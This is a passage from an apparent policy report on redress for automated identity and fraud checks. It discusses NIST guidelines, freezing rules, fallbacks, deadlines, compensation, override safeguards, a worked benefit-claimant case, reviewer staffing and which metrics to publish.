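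Indian banks are also under growing pressure to freeze more transactions. On 29 October 2026 the Supreme Court was hearing a case that began when an elderly couple lost 10.5 million rupees to criminals who used forged court orders. Roy reports in *Supreme Court to vet RBI’s digital fraud regulations before notification* that the judges wanted banks to suspend unusual transactions and to repay victims in full where failed checks had allowed the fraud. The chief justice asked why an unusually large transfer from a pensioner's savings should not trigger an intervention.

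A hold of a few days would have helped that couple. But a bank that must repay every fraud it carelessly misses, and owes nothing for the honest payments it stops, does best by freezing on very slight suspicion, about a 2 percent chance of fraud in the earlier illustration. British banks must at least cover the interest and charges a customer incurs because of a delayed payment. In describing the Indian rules, Gupta mentions no compensation for customers whose money a bank held by mistake.

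## How to design review, escalation and redress

The laws described above often give people a right to review but seldom explain how to run a review. The 2025 NIST standard by Temoshok and colleagues is more practical. It requires organisations to set up a dedicated redress function whose staff impartially review the evidence, ask for more if they need it and resolve the problem "expeditiously". People must be able to track their complaints and easily find instructions on a public website.

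### What NIST requires and what it recommends

| Subject | Required | Only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, delays and difficulties | Redress that is easy to find and use | Testing new redress methods with users |
| Failed fraud checks | A redress procedure | A trusted referee for people who fail online |
| Errors and exceptions | Documented procedures | Trusted referees, and people who vouch for an applicant |
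| Automated suspicion | Review by a person before a database match bars enrolment | Review by a person of images that software thinks are forged |
| Staff who compare faces | Training, a test and a yearly retest | Automated document checks to support staff working by video |
| Performance | A programme of continuous evaluation | Particular measures, such as abandonment |

According to NIST's slide presentation *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025), the final guidelines let providers choose how to handle exceptions, whereas an earlier draft would have made trusted referees compulsory. Providers may also combine an exception with limited or temporary access. For applicants under 18, however, they must let someone vouch for the applicant.

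NIST's override rule requires staff who can override "issue adjudication outputs generated by algorithmic support mechanisms". Read literally, that covers software that decides complaints, but perhaps not the face match that led to the complaint. ATARC's *Implementation Guide* (2026), written by identity specialists from federal agencies and industry, has a better rule, though it goes further than NIST's text. It applies the override rule to failed identity checks as well, and adds that in high-value transactions a failed biometric or document scan must never be final without a path to human review.

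The standard binds federal agencies and applies to their identity providers mainly through contracts. It is voluntary for banks, and for state benefit agencies unless a law or contract requires them to follow it. Even a federal agency may replace a required control with an alternative if it documents its reasons. NIST wrote the guidelines for access to online services, so they don't directly govern a bank's decision to freeze a payment. ATARC suggests that agencies set up redress and override procedures between the sixth and eighteenth months of their transition, so it's too early to know how well the rules work.

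### How strong the evidence is for each principle

| Design principle | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A fallback that doesn't depend on the failed factor | Experiments show harm without one, but none isolates the benefit of adding one |
| Narrow freezes that leave money to live on | Judgment, supported by official records |
| Deadlines for escalation and restoring access | Judgment, supported by records of long delays |
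| A reviewer with new evidence and authority | Experiments show that a second look at the same evidence works badly; the rest is judgment |
| Reasons the person can act on | Judgment, supported by individual cases |
| Correcting every copy of a flag | Judgment, supported by individual cases |
| Compensation | Judgment, supported by arithmetic |
| Safeguards on overrides | Mostly judgment; face-matching experiments support giving two approvers different tasks |

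### A fallback that survives the first failure

A bank that offers text messages, email and an app as fallbacks may still rely on a single phone. NIST tells providers to encourage users to keep at least two separate ways to log in. A user can recover an ordinary two-factor account by supplying two recovery codes sent by different methods, combining one code with a factor they still have, or repeating identity proofing. A code printed at enrolment or sent to a trusted friend would still work if the user lost their phone.

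Offering a choice of identity providers doesn't help if they all use the same difficult process. Britain's former Verify system let people choose among five, but only 29 percent of welfare claimants managed to create an account, according to a 2023 comment on NIST's draft by two university groups, the Digital Welfare State Project and Temple University iLIT. Many got stuck entering their details or scanning documents. Pennsylvania instead offered unemployment claimants in-person appointments, and served nearly 34,000 of them between May 2022 and March 2023. That shows demand for in-person help, though some of those people might have managed online.

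Staff also have to tell people that the fallback exists. Government offices in Kenya could accept alternatives to a fingerprint from social security recipients, but had offered one to fewer than 10 percent of them. In India, people without documents could enrol in Aadhaar through an approved "introducer", yet by 2016 this route accounted for 0.03 percent of Aadhaar numbers. Few people may have needed it, but some organisations were also reluctant to take part because they feared legal liability. NIST's version of this route requires anyone who vouches for an applicant to pass an identity check at least as strict as the applicant's. This makes it harder to invent a referee, but the route may not help applicants whose friends also lack documents.

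The main drawback of a fallback is the risk of fraud. Woodruff and colleagues warn that account recovery is often one of the least secure parts of a system. Drawing on expert review of 37 cases, they advise making it at least as strong as the main check. A strong fallback can be slow without being hard to pass. For example, most people with a broken camera can easily show a passport at a counter, but doing so is risky for a thief in another country. NIST also allows a printed "continuation code", which lets an applicant begin online and finish in person without starting again.

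### What a flag may freeze

A flag should stop only what looks suspicious. If someone orders an unusual transfer to a new payee, the bank can hold that transfer and still let their rent payment go through. If someone asks a benefit agency to pay into a different account, the agency can hold the change and keep paying into the old one. When the whole account is under suspicion, the bank can still release a fixed sum for living costs.

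Suppose a flag has a 15 percent chance of being right, as in the earlier illustration, and the bank releases a £200 allowance during a two-week freeze. The bank loses the £200 if the customer is a fraudster. Suppose the money prevents £400 of the £500 harm assumed earlier if the customer is honest. On average, the allowance costs £30 (0.15 × £200) and prevents £340 of harm (0.85 × £400). The allowance is worth paying unless the chance of fraud exceeds two-thirds.

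That calculation would fail if criminals could open thousands of accounts and collect £200 from each. The allowance should therefore go to people whose payment history began before the suspicious event. A new claimant could collect a first payment in person after showing identification. Court orders and money-laundering rules may stop a bank from releasing any money without permission.

### Deadlines

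NIST expects providers to have a policy for finishing identity proofing promptly once an applicant has met every requirement, but it sets no time limit. The two university groups cite reports of claimants waiting days or even weeks for a trusted referee. A useful rule would set a date when a case moves to a more senior person, and a later date when payments restart unless that person has recorded specific evidence of fraud.

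Requests to change bank details need a different default. If the deadline passes, the change should stay blocked and the agency should keep paying the old account. Otherwise, a thief would only have to wait for the change to take effect.

Deadlines can also push staff to refuse a difficult case just to close it in time, so auditors should look closely at refusals made on the last day. India's new limit on bank holds may eventually show how often this happens.

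### Reviewers, reasons and corrections

In one experiment, reviewers comparing photographs rejected a third of genuine people, so a person who appeals a failed selfie needs a reviewer who can consider other evidence. Temoshok and colleagues explain how a trusted referee can help when an applicant's details don't match the records. The provider lists the extra documents it accepts, and the referee reviews evidence of changes such as a recent move or a new name. If no reliable record exists, the referee can check whether the applicant's documents agree with each other. Providers may also accept expired documents, which could help an older person who no longer drives.

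The reviewer also needs the power to act, which ration dealers in Jharkhand lacked even when they knew the family. A referee who handles a failed fraud check must receive a summary of what failed, or they might approve an applicant without knowing about the warning sign.

Referees must also learn to recognise distress, confusion and coercion as signs that someone is trying to manipulate them or is under another person's control. But someone who has just lost their income may well be distressed and confused, so referees should respond to these signs by asking another question rather than treating them as grounds for refusal.

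How much an institution should explain depends on what went wrong. If a photograph is blurred, the software can display that as the reason. The institution can give everyone who fails a records check the same list of documents that might settle it, without revealing which detail was wrong. When it flags suspected fraud, it can usually tell the person what it has put on hold, until when, and what evidence would release it. Any explanation may help some criminals, so the institution should have testers try to exploit the messages before it puts them into use.

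Clearing a fraud flag in one system may leave copies in others. NIST requires identity providers to tell the agencies they serve about suspected fraud, but only recommends that agencies report back when an investigation finds none. A flag can therefore spread more reliably than its correction. Each flag should carry a reference number, an expiry date and a list of every system that received it. The case should stay open until each recipient confirms the correction. This takes staff time and creates another sensitive record to protect, but it could prevent cases like that of Jonee Armstrong, whose account stayed locked after she passed ID.me's checks.

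The Digital Welfare State Project and Temple University iLIT suggest that an agency could run a single complaints route covering every stage of the identity system. Claimants would then deal with the agency they know, and the agency would have to follow up with its contractor.

### Compensation

NIST's redress rules don't require compensation. A fair scheme would repay withheld money immediately, cover proven losses such as overdraft fees, and automatically add a fixed sum for each day the person waited. If HM Revenue & Customs had paid £10 a day to the 14,156 claimants whose payments it wrongly suspended, assuming a two-week wait, it would have spent about £2 million, compared with the £60 million it claimed to have saved.

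Compensation also makes institutions count the customer's loss when they set a threshold, as in the earlier calculation, so they would block fewer people and let through some more fraud. But an institution could avoid daily payments by refusing people quickly, which is another reason to audit refusals.

### Keeping overrides safe

NIST requires controls against collusion by staff who can influence identity decisions. Two-person approval is one such control, provided the second person checks the documents and the procedure instead of repeating the face comparison. Assigning cases at random would add protection, because a criminal who had bribed one reviewer couldn't choose who handled the case. It makes sense to reserve two-person approval for changes that let money leave an account, because requiring it for every forgotten PIN would waste time.

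Limits on a newly restored account reduce the damage when a reviewer makes a mistake. The customer could pay existing bills at once but would have to wait a few days to make large transfers or add new payees. In the earlier example, review became harmful once about 136 impostors joined the queue. If the limits cut each loss from £1,000 to £200, that number would rise to about 680. This assumes that someone discovers each fraud before the limits end. An honest customer who urgently needs to pay a deposit on a flat would still have to wait or ask for an exception.

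NIST requires providers to send a notice after every account recovery, which gives the rightful owner a chance to discover fraud in time. Providers must support at least two addresses for these notices. They must also send the notice by post if the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code. Otherwise, a thief who controlled the owner's email could receive both the code and the warning.

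A call-back should go to a number on file before the suspicious request. The call also has to protect the customer from impostors, so the agent can leave a case number and ask the customer to ring the number printed on their card or letters. If the old phone is gone, a letter or a counter visit is safer than calling a number the person has just supplied.

NIST requires the provider to record, for each referee session, why it used a referee, who the referee was, what evidence they saw and what they decided. The referee has to explain a refusal but not an approval. A bank that wants to detect bribery or carelessness should record reasons for both.

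Auditors should also sample both approvals and refusals. If they find no fraud in a sample of 200 approvals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Test callers can supplement the samples if some pose as thieves and others are genuine customers with awkward problems. Managers should judge staff on both kinds of error, approving thieves and refusing genuine customers.

### One case from failure to closure

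Suppose Ellen receives disability benefit and her next payment is due on Friday. She is hoarse from a chest infection and has a new phone number. On Monday she rings the agency to give it the details of a new bank account. Her old account is still open. The timings below are design choices, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

| Time | Event | Who decides | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
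| Monday 10:00 | Voice check fails twice | Software | Transfer the call to an agent |
| 10:05 | The passcode goes to Ellen's old number | Call agent | Try another login method or open a case, but not change bank details |
| 10:15 | Failed checks, a new phone and new bank details trigger a fraud flag | Software | Hold the change of bank details only |
| By 11:00 | Ellen needs to know what has happened | Call agent | Send the case number, reason and list of documents to every address on file |
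| By Tuesday 17:00 | Ellen shows her passport and a hospital letter by video or at a counter | Reviewer | Restore telephone access with a PIN, switch off the voice check, recommend the bank change |
| By Wednesday 17:00 | The recommendation needs a second approval | Second approver | Approve the change, refuse it or ask for more evidence |
| Thursday 17:00 | Any undecided case moves up | Senior officer | Decide the case or record what evidence is missing |
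| Friday | Benefit is due | Payment system | Pay the old account as usual |
| Next Monday | The waiting period ends | Payment system | Start using the new account if the change has approval and nobody has objected |
| By next Friday | The case closes | Reviewer | Clear every copy of the flag, repay Ellen's costs, offer a new voice enrolment |

If Ellen goes back into hospital and never replies, the agency keeps paying into her old account. The request to change accounts expires after 30 days, and the agency doesn't record her silence as fraud. If her old account had closed, she could collect Friday's payment at a counter. If the reviewer refuses her request, she receives the reasons and can appeal to someone who hasn't handled the case.

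The same steps work reasonably well against a thief. He can imitate a hoarse pensioner, but the money keeps going to Ellen, and she receives a notice about a request she never made. A relative who lives with her and opens her post is more dangerous. The document check offers some protection, but a reviewer may still mistake a sister for Ellen.

### How many reviewers

Suppose the agency receives 100,000 voice-checked calls a month and 5 percent fail, close to the newer network's first-day rate in the laboratory. If call agents settle 80 percent of those 5,000 failures on the spot, 1,000 cases remain. Each takes a reviewer 45 minutes and a second approver 15 minutes. An employee has about 125 hours a month for casework, and the agency plans to fill 80 percent of them to leave room for busy weeks:

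reviewers = 1,000 cases × 1 hour ÷ (125 hours × 0.8) = 10

Ten reviewers at £4,000 a month each cost £40,000 a month. They pay for themselves if they prevent 80 lockouts at £500 each, or 8 percent of the 1,000 cases they see. The quality of the first fallback affects the budget more than small savings in review time. If call agents could settle only half the failures, 2,500 cases would remain and the agency would need 25 reviewers.

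Now suppose the agency raises its threshold during a wave of fraud and failures double, producing 2,000 cases a month. Ten reviewers working every available hour can finish only 1,250. After one month, 750 people are waiting and a new case takes about 18 days to reach a reviewer, so the agency can no longer meet the Tuesday deadline. An agency should therefore cap new holds at the number its reviewers can handle. HMRC did something similar when it restarted its child benefit checks at 50 new cases a week.

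### What to measure and publish

| Measure | How to count it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| False rejections by group | Genuine people refused, divided by genuine people who tried | Treating everyone who gave up as a fraudster |
| Abandonment | People who stop without failing, at each step | Counting only completed applications |
| Time to restore access | From the first failure until the person gets in or receives the money | Starting the clock when a reviewer opens the case |
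| Appeal outcomes | People blocked, people who sought review and people who succeeded | Publishing only the success rate |
| Override errors | Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals in random audits | Auditing only approvals |
| Loss and repair | Money withheld, repaid and added as compensation | Counting every stopped payment as a saving |

NIST recommends several of these, including abandonment and the average time to resolve a redress request. But an average can hide very long waits. If 95 people regain access in one day and five wait 60 days, the average is about four days. A service should also publish the median and the share of cases that missed the deadline.

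NIST's "estimated adjusted fail rate" needs care because it corrects for attempts that the organisation suspects were fraudulent. Suppose 12,000 of an agency's 100,000 applicants fail, and the agency suspects 8,000 of them of fraud. It could report that only about 4 percent of applicants were honest people who failed. If half of the suspects were honest, the true figure would be about twice as high. The agency can check how many were honest by following up a random sample of the suspects.

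Comparing groups also raises a privacy problem, since a service may not know its customers' race or disabilities. NIST suggests using information the service already has, such as age, sex or postcode, where possible. This data can reveal a problem in one district, but it would probably miss one that affects blind customers across the country. Voluntary tests with disabled users would catch some of the problems this data misses.

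NIST requires providers to publish the results of their biometric tests, but not how many people abandoned the process or won on review. Providers also assess their own redress procedures. The two university groups wanted outside oversight and pointed to Britain's trust framework for identity companies, which was still in development in 2023. The framework required each company to report every year to a governing body on which groups its service had excluded or might exclude, why, and what the company would do about it. A benefit agency could publish a similar report alongside its estimate of fraud prevented, so that legislators see both before deciding whether to make the checks stricter.
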